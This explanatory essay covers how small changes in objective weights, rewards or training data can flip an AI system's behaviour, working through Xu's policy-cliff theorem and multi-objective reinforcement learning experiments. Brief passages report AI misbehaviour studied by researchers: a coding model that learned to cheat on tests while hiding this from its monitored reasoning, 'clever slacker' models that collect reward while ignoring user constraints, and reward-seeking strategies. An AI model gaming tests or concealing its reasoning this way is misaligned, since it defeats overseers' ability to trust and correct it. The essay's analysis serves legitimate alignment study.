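# Why small changes in an AI system's objectives can flip its behaviour

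## How a small change in weights can reverse a choice

Most AI systems have several objectives. A delivery robot should arrive soon and avoid running into people, and a chat assistant should please its users without misleading them. Many systems handle conflicts between objectives with *objective weights*, numbers that set how much each objective counts against the others. A slight change in a weight usually changes behaviour slightly or not at all, but sometimes it leads to a completely different course of action. Researchers and companies have reported similar reversals after small changes to training rewards, training data and written instructions. A *behavioural cliff* is a large change in a system's policy that follows a small change in weights, data or instructions.

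A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks actions in each situation, either one fixed action or probabilities over several. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts its policy towards actions that led to higher rewards. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside its neural network. Engineers also call these "weights", but they are different from objective weights. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the user's conversation to influence the model's behaviour without changing its parameters.

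### Three plans and one weight

Suppose an agent has a job to do and three plans for doing it. Each plan has a score for speed and a score for caution, both out of ten: Fast (10, 2), Middle (5.5, 5.5) and Careful (2, 10). To rank the plans the agent needs a single number for each. *Scalarisation* means combining the scores on several objectives into one number, usually by a weighted sum. With weight *w* on speed and 1 − *w* on caution, the sum is

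total = *w* × speed + (1 − *w*) × caution.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the standard definition, in which the weights are positive and add up to 1, and each weight determines how much one unit of its objective contributes to the total. The survey uses the example of a mine where different policies yield different expected quantities of several minerals, and the weights are the day's prices per kilo. When prices change, the best policy can change even though the mineral deposits are the same.

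Fast scores 2 + 8*w*, Careful scores 10 − 8*w*, and Middle scores 5.5 whatever the weight. At *w* = 0.49, Careful scores 6.08, Fast 5.92 and Middle 5.5, so the agent picks Careful. At *w* = 0.51, Fast scores 6.08 and Careful 5.92, so the agent picks Fast. The winning total is the same in both cases, but the chosen plan's speed score rises from 2 to 10 and its caution score falls from 10 to 2.

Fast and Careful both score 6 at *w* = 0.5, which lies between those two settings. A setting of the weights at which two or more options score the same is called a *tie*. The *margin* is the gap in score between the best option and the next best, and it shrinks to zero as the weight approaches the tie.

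| *w* | Plan chosen | Best score | Margin | Speed of chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Careful | 9.20 | 3.70 | 2 |
| 0.25 | Careful | 8.00 | 2.50 | 2 |
| 0.40 | Careful | 6.80 | 1.30 | 2 |
| 0.49 | Careful | 6.08 | 0.16 | 2 |
| 0.50 | Careful or Fast | 6.00 | 0 | 2 or 10 |
| 0.51 | Fast | 6.08 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 0.60 | Fast | 6.80 | 1.30 | 10 |
| 0.75 | Fast | 8.00 | 2.50 | 10 |
| 0.90 | Fast | 9.20 | 3.70 | 10 |

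Plotted against *w*, the best score is a V with its point at *w* = 0.5. Each plan's score is a straight line whose slope is the plan's speed minus its caution, which is −8 for Careful and +8 for Fast. The best score follows the line of whichever plan the agent has chosen. The agent switches plans where the two lines cross, so the jump in its behaviour changes the slope of the best score abruptly but leaves no gap in the score itself.

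The same reasoning applies to any number of plans, or policies. If each policy's score is a weighted sum, it changes linearly with the weights, and the best score is the maximum of these linear functions. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for agents that act over many steps, the best attainable value is continuous, convex and piecewise linear in the weights. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, found that under changes to rewards in general, too, the best value is stable but the choice of policy can be unstable.

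The best plan's total score is a poor indicator of how close an agent is to switching plans. Moving *w* from 0.20 to 0.22 lowers the best score from 8.40 to 8.24 without changing the plan, while moving it from 0.49 to 0.51 reverses the plan with no change in the best score. The margin between the top two plans is a better guide. Near the tie, each 0.01 of weight shifts the gap between Fast and Careful by 0.16, so an agent with a margin of 0.16 is 0.01 away from switching. A small margin matters when the runner-up would do something very different, but a tie between two nearly identical plans is harmless.

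Switching plans at a tie can matter to people even though the agent gives both plans the same total score. Whoever chose a weight of 0.5 on speed probably did not mean to rule out 0.45, and for someone whose true weight is 0.45, Careful is worth 6.4 and Fast 5.6. For someone at 0.3, the figures are 7.6 and 4.4. People who have to live alongside the agent also experience its speed and its caution separately, rather than as a combined score.

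The size of the jump depends on which other plans are available. If Middle is raised to (7, 7), it scores 7 at every weight. Careful then scores highest below *w* = 0.375, Middle between 0.375 and 0.625, and Fast above 0.625. The single jump of eight points in speed becomes two jumps, of five and three points, and moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 no longer changes the choice. A small change can still cause a switch near the new thresholds. An agent at 0.374 is as close to one as the earlier agent was at 0.499. More good plans in between would make the jumps smaller still. If the available plans formed a smooth quarter-circle of radius ten, from all speed to all caution, moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 would raise the chosen speed only from 6.93 to 7.21.

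The original Middle, at (5.5, 5.5), does not help in this way, because it is not the best plan at any weight, even though neither rival beats it on both objectives. It may still be what most people would do. For example, a trusted operator doing the same job might pick Fast 5% of the time, Middle 90% and Careful 5%. These figures are a *base distribution*, the probabilities with which a trusted or ordinary policy would choose each option. A base distribution can serve as a reference for judging or restraining an agent. An agent that copied the operator would average 5.55 on both speed and caution, so its average total would be 5.55 at every weight, and its behaviour would not flip when the weight changed. But it would score 0.53 points less than the best plan at *w* = 0.49, and 3.65 points less at *w* = 0.10.

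### True jumps and steep slopes

The agent's choice is discontinuous at *w* = 0.5. Any change in *w* that crosses this tie, however small, moves speed by the full eight points. This holds only because the agent always takes the top-scoring plan, and many systems choose with probabilities instead. The common rule, softmax, makes each option's probability proportional to exp(score/temperature), where the *temperature* sets how strongly the policy favours higher-scoring options. At a low temperature, the policy nearly always takes the top-scoring one.

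Under softmax, the odds of Fast against Careful are exp(16(*w* − 0.5) / temperature). At temperature 1, moving *w* from 0.49 to 0.51 raises those odds from 0.85 to 1.17, which hardly anyone would notice. At temperature 0.1, the same move raises them from about 0.2 to about 5. At temperature 0.01, they go from nine million to one against Fast to nine million to one in favour, and an observer with only those two readings could not tell this steep but continuous change from a true jump. Smaller steps would show the difference, because between *w* = 0.4999 and 0.5001 at that same temperature, the softmax agent's odds move only from 0.85 to 1.17, while an agent that always takes the best plan still switches completely. This does not matter in practice to someone who sets weights to two decimal places, but it affects whether testing at intermediate settings could have given any warning.

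Language models produce text by this kind of rule, so the steepness of their slopes can be measured. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and answer with a single letter. They read the internal scores behind the answer directly for the seven open models and worked mostly from repeated answers for the five commercial ones. They then fitted a weighted trade-off, in which a portfolio's value is its return minus β times a measure of risk (the squared return plus the squared standard deviation). β acts as an objective weight, and a second number, κ, measures how sharply a difference in value affects the choice.

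All twelve models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. The spread in κ was much wider, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4. One sample question offers a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The two options tie when β is 0.0167, so every model should lean towards the second. Based on the fitted values, at temperature 1, Gemma 4 would choose it with odds of roughly two thousand to one, and Llama 3.1 8B would choose it about 53% of the time. The same small change in β would move Gemma 4's log-odds nearly forty times as far as Llama 3.1 8B's.

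Buchanan and Foster describe the responses as smooth, and all twelve models scored perfectly on their continuity test. But the test is lenient, because a model passes if its preference switches sides anywhere along a series of intermediate portfolios, even if it switches suddenly. The stronger evidence is that a formula in which the log-odds change steadily with return and risk accounts for 89% to 98% of the variation in the seven open models. At temperature zero, a model that otherwise shifts gradually will jump from one choice to the other where they tie, because it always gives the top-scoring answer. This happens with no change to its parameters.

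### Whether language models have objective weights

The three-plan example states *w* explicitly. In a commercial language model, explicit weights like *w* exist only during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company first fine-tunes a model on ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which rate the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The signals "and their relative weighting" shape the model's final behaviour, but nobody can find those weights in the finished model.

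Developers also don't usually give a finished model a formula. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority and covers much of the rest in prose. One passage covers a trade-off very close to speed against caution. The model should minimise irreversible actions and prefer reversible approaches, but balance this against finishing the task quickly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such guidance as a way to get consistent choices "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule".

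A weighted sum can still describe a model's choices from the outside, and training can instil one. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters, each with a random set of weights on five attributes of a purchase, such as the ceiling height of a flat. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character and never showed the models the weights. When the models then made new choices on the characters' behalf, the weights that best explained those choices correlated with the hidden ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. When asked to state the weights they were using, the models were less accurate, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two preset values of β and report a close match. In both studies, a change in data did act as a change in weights, but the researchers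 had generated the data from a weighted sum.

The evidence is less clear for models without such training. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave four families of models pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and two other attributes, and fitted a weighted sum of the attributes to the models' choices. The sum predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems, but the attribute it identified as most important matched the one the model named only 61.0% of the time. To test which was more accurate, they took 314 cases of disagreement and deleted one attribute at a time. Deleting the attribute identified by the sum changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, against 36.0% for the attribute the model had named. The fitted sum is therefore a better guide to behaviour than the model's own account, though it mispredicts about one choice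 in five, and Freedman and Toni call the structure they recovered "probabilistic and local" rather than a fixed preference.

With a weighted sum, adding a hopeless fourth plan at (1, 1) to the example would not change the comparison between Fast and Careful. Models can also break this rule. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two, the models' relative odds between the original pair shifted, in some models by a great deal. The order of the options also mattered. The ranking mostly stayed the same, and these effects could change the answer only where the model was already close to indifferent, which is also where a cliff would be.

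Calling a change in fine-tuning data or in a system prompt a "weight shift" is therefore an analogy, and it must be justified in each case. If it holds, the model should have been near a tie between two behaviours before the change, and the same change should have little effect on a model that strongly favours one of them. Increasing the change gradually should also make the behaviour switch at some threshold. Researchers can test this fairly cleanly with data, because they can raise the share of bad examples a fraction of a percent at a time. Prompts are harder to test because no wording lies halfway between including a sentence and leaving it out. If the behaviour reverses after one line is added, researchers can't tell from that result alone whether it jumped or changed steeply but continuously.

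## The "policy cliff" theorem and its test on a large model

The agent in the three-plan example makes only one choice. A language model makes a choice for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, and its reward may arrive only after thousands of tokens. In July 2025, Xu, of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, proved that such systems have cliffs too. The proof applies to optimal policies, which earn the most reward possible, and trained models only approximate them.

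### Stable values, unstable choices

Xu uses a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Later rewards count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (at least 0 and less than 1) for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 after one step's delay and about 0.35 after ten.

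The value of an action is the reward it brings immediately plus the discounted rewards that follow if the agent acts as well as possible from then on:

Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + γ × (the best Q in the next state, averaged over possible next states).

The best action in a state is the one with the highest Q. Now suppose someone edits the rewards, changing none of them by more than δ, and let D be the largest resulting change in any value. The immediate reward has moved by at most δ and the discounted future by at most γD. So D ≤ δ + γD, which rearranges to

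D ≤ δ / (1 − γ).

This standard result means that values are stable. If γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, no value changes by more than 0.1. The change reaches this limit when every reward rises by δ, because the agent then collects an extra δ at each step forever.

The agent's choices have no such protection, because the set of best actions can suddenly shrink. If two tokens are both worth exactly 10, both are best, but if one rises to 10.001, the other drops out of the set. A tiny change in reward can't make an action best if it was clearly worse before. Xu shows that the choice varies continuously with the reward where the best action is unique and stays unique under all sufficiently similar rewards. A language model picks from a finite vocabulary, so "continuously" here means that the choice stays exactly the same until the rewards have moved far enough to create a tie, where the choice is discontinuous.

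To prove this, Xu works backwards from values to rewards. Suppose actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ tie in state *s*₀ and the agent picks *a*₁. Raise the value of *a*₂ by a small amount ε and leave all other values alone. Rearranging the equation for Q then gives the rewards that would produce exactly these values:

R(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − γ × (the best Q in the next state, averaged over possible next states).

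The new rewards give ε more than the original ones for *a*₂ in *s*₀. They also give slightly less for any step that leads to *s*₀, to keep the value of that step the same now that reaching *s*₀ is worth more. No reward changes by more than (1 + γ)ε. The optimal agent now has to pick *a*₂. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no limit on the size of reward changes, however small, can guarantee that a tied choice stays the same. But an equally small change in favour of *a*₁ would leave the agent's choice as it was.

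Choosing at random among the tied actions doesn't remove the jump. An agent that chooses evenly among *m* tied actions picks *a*₂ with probability 1/*m* before the change and with probability 1 after it. With two tied actions, half of the probability moves to *a*₂, and with ten, nine tenths does. Xu proves that a bonus for randomness during training removes the jump, but the agent then sometimes picks worse actions.

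### How large a margin is safe

The bound on values leads to a simple safety test, although Xu doesn't state it. Suppose the best action in a state beats the next best by some margin. If no reward changes by more than δ, the best action's value can fall by at most δ/(1 − γ), and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount. The best action therefore stays best if

margin > 2δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, any margin above 0.2 is safe. With γ = 0.99, the margin has to exceed 2, because small changes in reward can add up over many more steps when an agent looks further ahead.

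In the three-plan example, nothing follows the choice, so γ is 0. Moving the weight on speed by 0.01 changes the scores of Fast and Careful by 0.08 each, so by the test, any margin above 0.16 is safe. The agent switched at exactly that margin. The test is exact here because the change in weight pushes the two scores in opposite directions. An agent can withstand much larger changes that push all its options the same way. For example, if a task never ends, adding 5 to every reward changes no margin.

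Training often gives a language model a single reward for a finished answer, with no discounting. The value of a token is then the reward of the best answer that can still follow it. If rewards change by at most δ, so does this value, so a token that leads the alternatives by more than 2δ remains the best choice. This margin has to hold at every point the policy reaches, because one near-tie early in an answer can change the rest of it, even if all the later choices have wide margins.

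The test also covers objective weights. For a system with several reward models, Xu combines their scores into one "effective reward", using weights that add up to 1 and can depend on the context. Xu holds the weights fixed and varies the rewards, but changing a weight also changes the effective reward. If two reward models give scores from 0 to 1, shifting 0.01 of weight from one to the other changes the effective reward by at most 0.01.

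The margins are hard to measure for a real language model. Engineers could have the model complete an answer many times from each of two possible next tokens and compare the success rates. Measuring the gap for a single choice with a standard error of 0.01 might take 5,000 completions from each token. This would also measure how well the current model continues from those tokens, while the theorem is about how well an optimal model would.

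### Ties from pass/fail rewards

In many training runs for reasoning, a model gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Xu argues that such rewards create a huge number of ties. A ten-line solution, a ten-page solution and a guess with an invented justification all earn 1 if the final answer is correct. The definition of value creates more ties. A token that starts a mistaken argument still has full value if an optimal model could later notice and correct the mistake, so early in an answer almost every token ties with every other.

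Xu's proofs require the discount factor γ to be below 1, which makes a reward at the end of a short answer worth slightly more than the same reward at the end of a long one. Without discounting, long and short answers tie exactly, and the reasoning about ties still works because answers have a maximum length.

Xu calls a model a "clever slacker" if it earns full reward while ignoring instructions that the reward doesn't cover. One of Xu's examples comes from Fu and colleagues, who studied reasoning-focused reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Its accuracy on maths problems rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met all of the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. This result would be expected if the reward didn't depend on the constraints. But it is weak evidence of a cliff, because a whole training run is not a small change and the drop was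 only 5.5 percentage points.

Developers can also break ties on purpose. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, did so to control how long a model reasons. They added an instruction to think for *N* tokens to each maths problem, with *N* picked at random between 100 and 4,000, and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 700 steps on this reward:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × (distance in tokens from *N*).

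If a prompt asks for 1,000 tokens, correct answers of 900 and 1,000 tokens would score the same without the penalty. With the penalty, the 1,000-token answer scores 0.03 higher, and any penalty above zero would have been enough to make an optimal policy choose it. After training, the average length of the model's answers to maths problems was within about 3% of the request. Its accuracy was only about 1% below that of the same model trained without length targets. On unfamiliar kinds of task, the length error was 20% to 40%.

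A penalty of 0.0003 per token can become large. Missing the target length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, and a correct answer that misses by more than 3,333 tokens scores below a wrong answer of the right length. Going 500 tokens over the target raises the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 15 percentage points. For a second version of the model, which treats the requested length as a maximum, Aggarwal and Welleck multiplied the two parts of the reward together. A wrong answer then earns 0 whatever its length, so it can never outscore a correct one. That version matched the accuracy of the model trained without length targets.

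Xu presents this work as a deliberately engineered jump in policy. But Aggarwal and Welleck kept the penalty at 0.0003 throughout, so their results don't show whether a penalty a hundred times smaller would have worked equally well or hardly at all. When they varied the prompt, the change was gradual, and accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the length the model used.

### How often a system meets a tie

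Exact ties are rare among all possible rewards. In the three-plan example, only a weight of 0.5 produces a tie for first place, and a weight picked at random from the whole range has zero probability of being exactly 0.5. A tie also has zero probability if someone picks every reward at random from a continuous range. Learned reward models, which give scores to many decimal places, are probably closer to that situation than pass/fail rewards, which by design give many answers the same score.

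However, someone who adjusts a weight doesn't have to land on a tie to be affected by it. If Careful is best at one setting and Fast at another, Careful's lead over Fast goes from positive to negative, and because it changes continuously, it must pass through zero in between. With a finite number of policies, there is always a tie somewhere between two weightings that have different best policies. A developer who finds a system too cautious and raises the weight on speed until it behaves differently has crossed at least one tie.

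When the objective is a weighted sum, a policy that is best at two weightings is also best at every weighting on the straight line between them, because another policy that scores no higher at either end can't score higher in between. For an optimal agent, finding that the same policy is best at both ends of a planned adjustment is therefore enough to rule out a cliff between them.

Near-ties are much more common than exact ones. In the three-plan example, weights within 0.01 of the tie make up 2% of the range. A language model makes hundreds of choices in one answer. If each had an independent 2% chance of being a near-tie, an answer with 200 choices would contain at least one 98% of the time. Most would be harmless near-ties between two ways of phrasing the same thing. We can't work out from the mathematics how many would be between very different behaviours, such as helping and refusing.

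### What training selects

A more serious objection, which Xu acknowledges, is that trained models are not optimal policies. The theorem describes the policy with the highest possible value, while real training moves a model's parameters in small, noisy steps and then stops. A common training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

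*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple equation for how a behaviour spreads under GRPO. Let π be the share of answers that show the behaviour, and *g* its advantage in reward, measured in standard deviations within the group. The log-odds of the behaviour then rise at a rate proportional to

*g* × π × (1 − π).

The model's developers estimated the constant of proportionality from a single training run. They report that a behaviour's initial frequency and its reward advantage together gave more accurate predictions of how it would change.

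The equation shows how training can bring a model closer to a cliff without reaching one. Suppose two behaviours start out equally common, and a slight reward advantage raises one of them to 62% of answers. With the same advantage, ten times as much training raises it to 94%, and a hundred times as much to 99.5%. If the advantage had favoured the other behaviour, the shares would have been 38%, 6% and 0.5%. Reversing a small difference in reward therefore changes the behaviour's share by 24 percentage points after the shortest run and by 99 after the longest. After any finite amount of training, the share still changes gradually with the reward difference, but the slope gets steeper as training continues, much as softmax does when the temperature falls, and its limit is the jump in the theorem.

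Because GRPO measures advantage in standard deviations, it can also magnify tiny differences. If half of a group's answers are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and a difference of 0.03 in the length penalty changes the advantage by only 0.06. If all the answers are correct, only length still affects the reward. With two equally common lengths, answers of one length then get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1, however small the penalty is. On problems a model has mastered, a tiny term in the reward can therefore determine the direction of training, much as it does in Xu's proof.

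Training also depends on what the model already does, which is not part of the theorem. By the same equation, the log-odds of a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers grow about 25 times more slowly than those of an equally rewarded behaviour at 50%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a trait can't spread because none of the available actions shows it, even if it would go together with high reward. A change in reward might therefore make a new policy optimal that training never reaches.

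*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with a game in which a key usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When the initial training text showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions, 9 of 10 reinforcement learning runs with small groups learned it, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the optimal policy. When the switch was too rare, reinforcement learning strengthened the existing habit and left the models worse off than without that training.

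Training can change traits that the reward ignores. In a simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but an unrewarded trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. If high-quality actions exist both with and without the trait, multiple policies are equally optimal, and the correlation in the starting model determines whether training makes the trait more or less common.

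Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring such pressures. It quantifies how different parts of training make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several training set-ups and models. They predict that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. One is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward instead of simply doing the task. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model, describes a threshold for this: the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to take over. Near that threshold, slightly more varied tasks could change which strategy wins. Xu's theorem would not predict this switch, because it concerns changes in reward.

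Behaviour can also change abruptly during training while the reward stays fixed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that an agent in a gridworld, a simple environment where it moves between squares, went from simple policies to more complex and better ones in sudden steps. Two runs with nearly identical rewards could behave very differently if training stopped when only one had taken the latest step.

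### The test on a 72-billion-parameter model

Xu also tested the idea on a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that reads both images and text. Training used three kinds of prompt, covering safety, human values and general tasks, and a separate reward model scored each kind. Model-1 was the baseline. Model-2 was trained on the same data in the same proportions, but with a slightly altered reward model for safety. Model-3 was trained with the original reward models, but without about 200 prompts that human annotators had struggled to classify as unsafe or normal.

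Both changes had large effects on safety and human-value benchmarks that differed from the training data. Xu says altering the safety reward model caused "significant and widespread performance shifts". The result for Model-3 fits the theory especially well, because helping and refusing are likely to earn similar scores on the ambiguous prompts, and the theory predicts that a small change in reward matters most when scores are close. But Xu didn't measure the margins between scores on these prompts or any others.

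Xu calls the change to the safety reward model slight but gives no figure for it, so readers can't tell whether the effect was out of proportion or compare the change with the safe margin. The theorem's δ is the largest difference in scores, not the average, so an altered reward model that scores most answers nearly the same could still have a large δ if it scores a few very differently.

Xu also doesn't report repeating the runs with different random seeds, which set chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Runs with the same reward can differ a great deal. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), one run with a reward that gave partial credit for overlapping words collapsed between steps 130 and 190, but a longer run with the same reward and a different seed reached the highest score in the study. In the key-and-hammer experiment,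 one of the ten runs failed to learn what the other nine learned. Removing 200 prompts can also change the order in which the model sees the rest, so part of the difference between Model-1 and Model-3 could be due to chance.

These comparisons come from much smaller models, and a 72-billion-parameter model might vary less between runs. Xu tried a second software framework and found similar training curves and final performance, which is some evidence against large random differences. But Xu gives no figures for that comparison, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap between the three models came from the changes.

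The rest of Xu's evidence comes from experiments that other researchers had published. In one of them, OpenAI researchers penalised a coding model when its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating on tests. The model learned to cheat without revealing it. The change in strategy is striking, but Xu concedes that the size of the change in reward is unknown. Xu also lists the lack of systematic, quantitative testing as a limitation of the work.

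Even a well-measured difference between two models couldn't show whether behaviour jumped or changed steeply but continuously. Benchmark scores are also averages over many prompts. If each prompt has its own tie at a slightly different reward, the model can flip on every one of them while the average score changes smoothly. A sudden shift in the average would mean that the model had flipped on many prompts at once.

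A better test would blend the old and new safety reward models in steps of 10%, train several models at each of the eleven settings, and record the answers to each prompt separately. If there is a jump, one step would account for most of the difference, and its effect would exceed the usual variation between seeds. With five seeds per setting, this takes 55 training runs, which is very expensive for a 72-billion-parameter model but feasible for one the size of Aggarwal and Welleck's.

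## Experiments in multi-objective reinforcement learning

In experiments on multi-objective reinforcement learning, researchers set the objectives' weights themselves, so they know exactly how large a change they made, unlike in Xu's test. Most of the agents play simple games or control simulated robots, so researchers can train them at many settings.

### Rewards with several parts

After each action, a multi-objective agent receives a vector with one number for each objective, instead of a single reward. In Deep Sea Treasure, a common test, a submarine gets (0, −1) for an ordinary move and (100, −1) for a move that ends at a treasure worth 100. The first number measures treasure and the second measures time. Adding up the vectors over a run gives a separate score for each objective.

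One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so any gain on one objective means a loss on another. In the three-plan example, Fast, Middle and Careful are all on the front, but a fourth plan at (1, 1) would not be.

A policy can be on the front without being the best at any weighting. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "convex coverage set" for a set of undominated policies that includes a best one for every weighting. Fast and Careful form such a set in the three-plan example. An agent that maximises a weighted sum never needs a policy from outside this set, and it switches policy only at weightings where the best member changes.

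Abels and colleagues mapped these borders for Minecart, a game in which a cart mines two ores, sells them and pays for fuel. The weights are the prices of the ores and fuel, and the map has seven regions, each with its own best policy. At one border, fuel becomes so expensive that the cart stops mining. Other borders separate policies that favour different ores. The mildest separate policies that have the same target but differ in how much the cart accelerates. The policies on either side of every border are tied there, but crossing one of the mildest borders would hardly change the cart's behaviour.

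### Why no weighting selects Middle

Middle can win only if its score of 5.5 is at least as high as both Fast's 2 + 8*w* and Careful's 10 − 8*w*. The first condition requires a weight of 0.4375 or less and the second requires 0.5625 or more, so no weight meets both. If Middle scored *m* on both objectives, it would win over a range of weights (*m* − 6)/4 wide, so *m* would have to exceed 6. On a graph of speed against caution, the point (6, 6) is halfway along the straight line from Fast to Careful. A plan below that line never has the highest weighted sum, even if most people would prefer it.

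The same thing happens in Deep Sea Treasure. Nguyen (2018) used a small version with three worthwhile options in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*: (1, −3), (26.25, −5) and (100, −7). The second is on the Pareto front, but it isn't optimal under any positive weights. Nguyen's agent found the first option with a treasure weight of 0.01 and the third with a treasure weight of 0.5.

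Nguyen doesn't give the weight at which the choice switches, but it can be calculated from the scores. With weight *w* on treasure and 1 − *w* on time, the first option scores 4*w* − 3 and the third 107*w* − 7, so they tie at about *w* = 0.039, where the second option is 0.94 behind. Raising *w* past the tie increases the treasure from 1 to 100 and the time from three moves to seven. These figures ignore discounting. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Nguyen used in training, the tie moves to about 0.046, because the largest treasure is also the furthest away. At a weight of 0.042, changing only the discount factor could therefore reverse the choice.

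A larger version has five options on the front, from (1, −3) to (100, −13). By the same arithmetic, the optimal agent switches from the first to the last when the weight on treasure reaches about 0.092, and it never chooses the three in between. Nguyen got the agent to choose in-between options by capping the treasure score before adding the weighted scores. In the small version, a cap of 20 turns the options into (1, −3), (20, −5) and (20, −7), and the agent then chooses the second at equal weights.

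### Mixture policies and single runs

A *mixture policy* chooses at random between two or more other policies, with fixed probabilities. An agent that tosses a coin before each job to choose between Fast and Careful scores an average of 6 on speed and 6 on caution, which beats Middle on both. So does any mixture that chooses Fast between about 44% and 56% of the time. Middle is therefore on the Pareto front only if the front excludes mixtures or if average scores are the wrong thing to compare.

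The coin-tossing agent's average total is 6 at every weight. The best plan also scores 6 at *w* = 0.5, so the coin toss is optimal there, as is every other mixture of Fast and Careful. At any other weight, one of the pure plans scores higher, though only by 0.08 at *w* = 0.49. An agent that maximises a weighted sum therefore never has a reason to prefer an even split, but an agent that tries to hit a target level on each objective can have one.

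The average also doesn't show what happens on each job. The coin-tossing agent rushes half its jobs, with a caution score of 2, and never does one with a speed of 6 and a caution of 6. When it rushes, the care it took on the previous job doesn't make the people in its way any safer.

Whether this matters depends on the order of two calculations. One method averages the outcomes first and then scores the average, which researchers call the scalarised expected return. The other scores each run and then averages the scores, which gives the expected scalarised return. For a weighted sum the two are always equal. They can differ for other rules, such as judging a plan by its weaker objective:

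| Policy | Weaker objective of the average outcome | Average of each run's weaker objective |
|---|---|---|
| Fast or Careful | 2 | 2 |
| Middle | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Even mixture of Fast and Careful | 6 | 2 |

The mixture is the best choice under the first method but as bad as always choosing Fast under the second. The first method may suit a fleet operator who cares only about yearly totals, such as fuel used against parcels delivered. The second suits cases where every run has to be acceptable, such as those involving collisions or medical advice. In Nguyen's small sea, an even mixture of the first and third options averages five moves and 50.5 in treasure per dive, almost twice the treasure of the middle option, but half of the dives bring back only 1.

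### Limiting the influence of each objective

Weighted training can remove a mixture of actions even when the agent starts with one. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) showed this in a tiny test called Simple World. The agent chooses once among three actions. Right is best for the first objective, left is best for the second, and up is a compromise. The agent starts out equally likely to choose each.

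With equal weights, the agent settled on up. It chose right when the first objective had 90% of the weight, and left when the second did. A weighted sum can therefore reach up as a compromise, but it cannot reach Middle. However, training soon put all the probability on a single action.

This happened even though the training method limits how far the policy can move in each update. As with GRPO, a small advantage builds up over many updates until one action has nearly all the probability.

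Abdolmaleki and colleagues' alternative keeps the objectives apart for longer. It first estimates how good each action is for each objective. For each objective separately, it then works out a new set of probabilities:

new probability ∝ current probability × exp(value for this objective / temperature for this objective).

A developer sets a limit, ε, for each objective instead of a weight. The limit caps how far the new probabilities can move from the current ones, measured by KL divergence. The method picks each objective's temperature to keep the change within that limit. It then trains a single policy to match all the new sets of probabilities as closely as possible, with a further limit on the total change, and repeats the process. In Simple World, without that last limit, the closest match would be the plain average of the sets.

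The researchers fixed the first objective's limit at 0.01 and raised the second's from 0 to 0.01. The final policy went from always choosing right, through random mixtures of right and up, to always choosing up. The formula suggests that mixtures can survive because one objective can raise a rare action's probability by more than the other can lower it. If up has a probability of only 0.01%, the second objective's proposal can still raise it about twelvefold under a limit of 0.002. The first objective's proposal can at most remove that 0.01%, so the average of the two proposals still raises the probability of up. The entropy bonus in Xu's proof, which rewards randomness, also keeps policies mixed.

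The limits also made the result independent of the units of reward. When the researchers multiplied all rewards for the first objective by 20, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 had the same effect as weights of 0.69 and 0.31 on the old scale. The weighted agent meant to prefer the second objective switched to right, as did the one with equal weights. With influence limits, the final policies stayed the same, because the method automatically finds a temperature 20 times higher, which gives the same probabilities for values 20 times larger.

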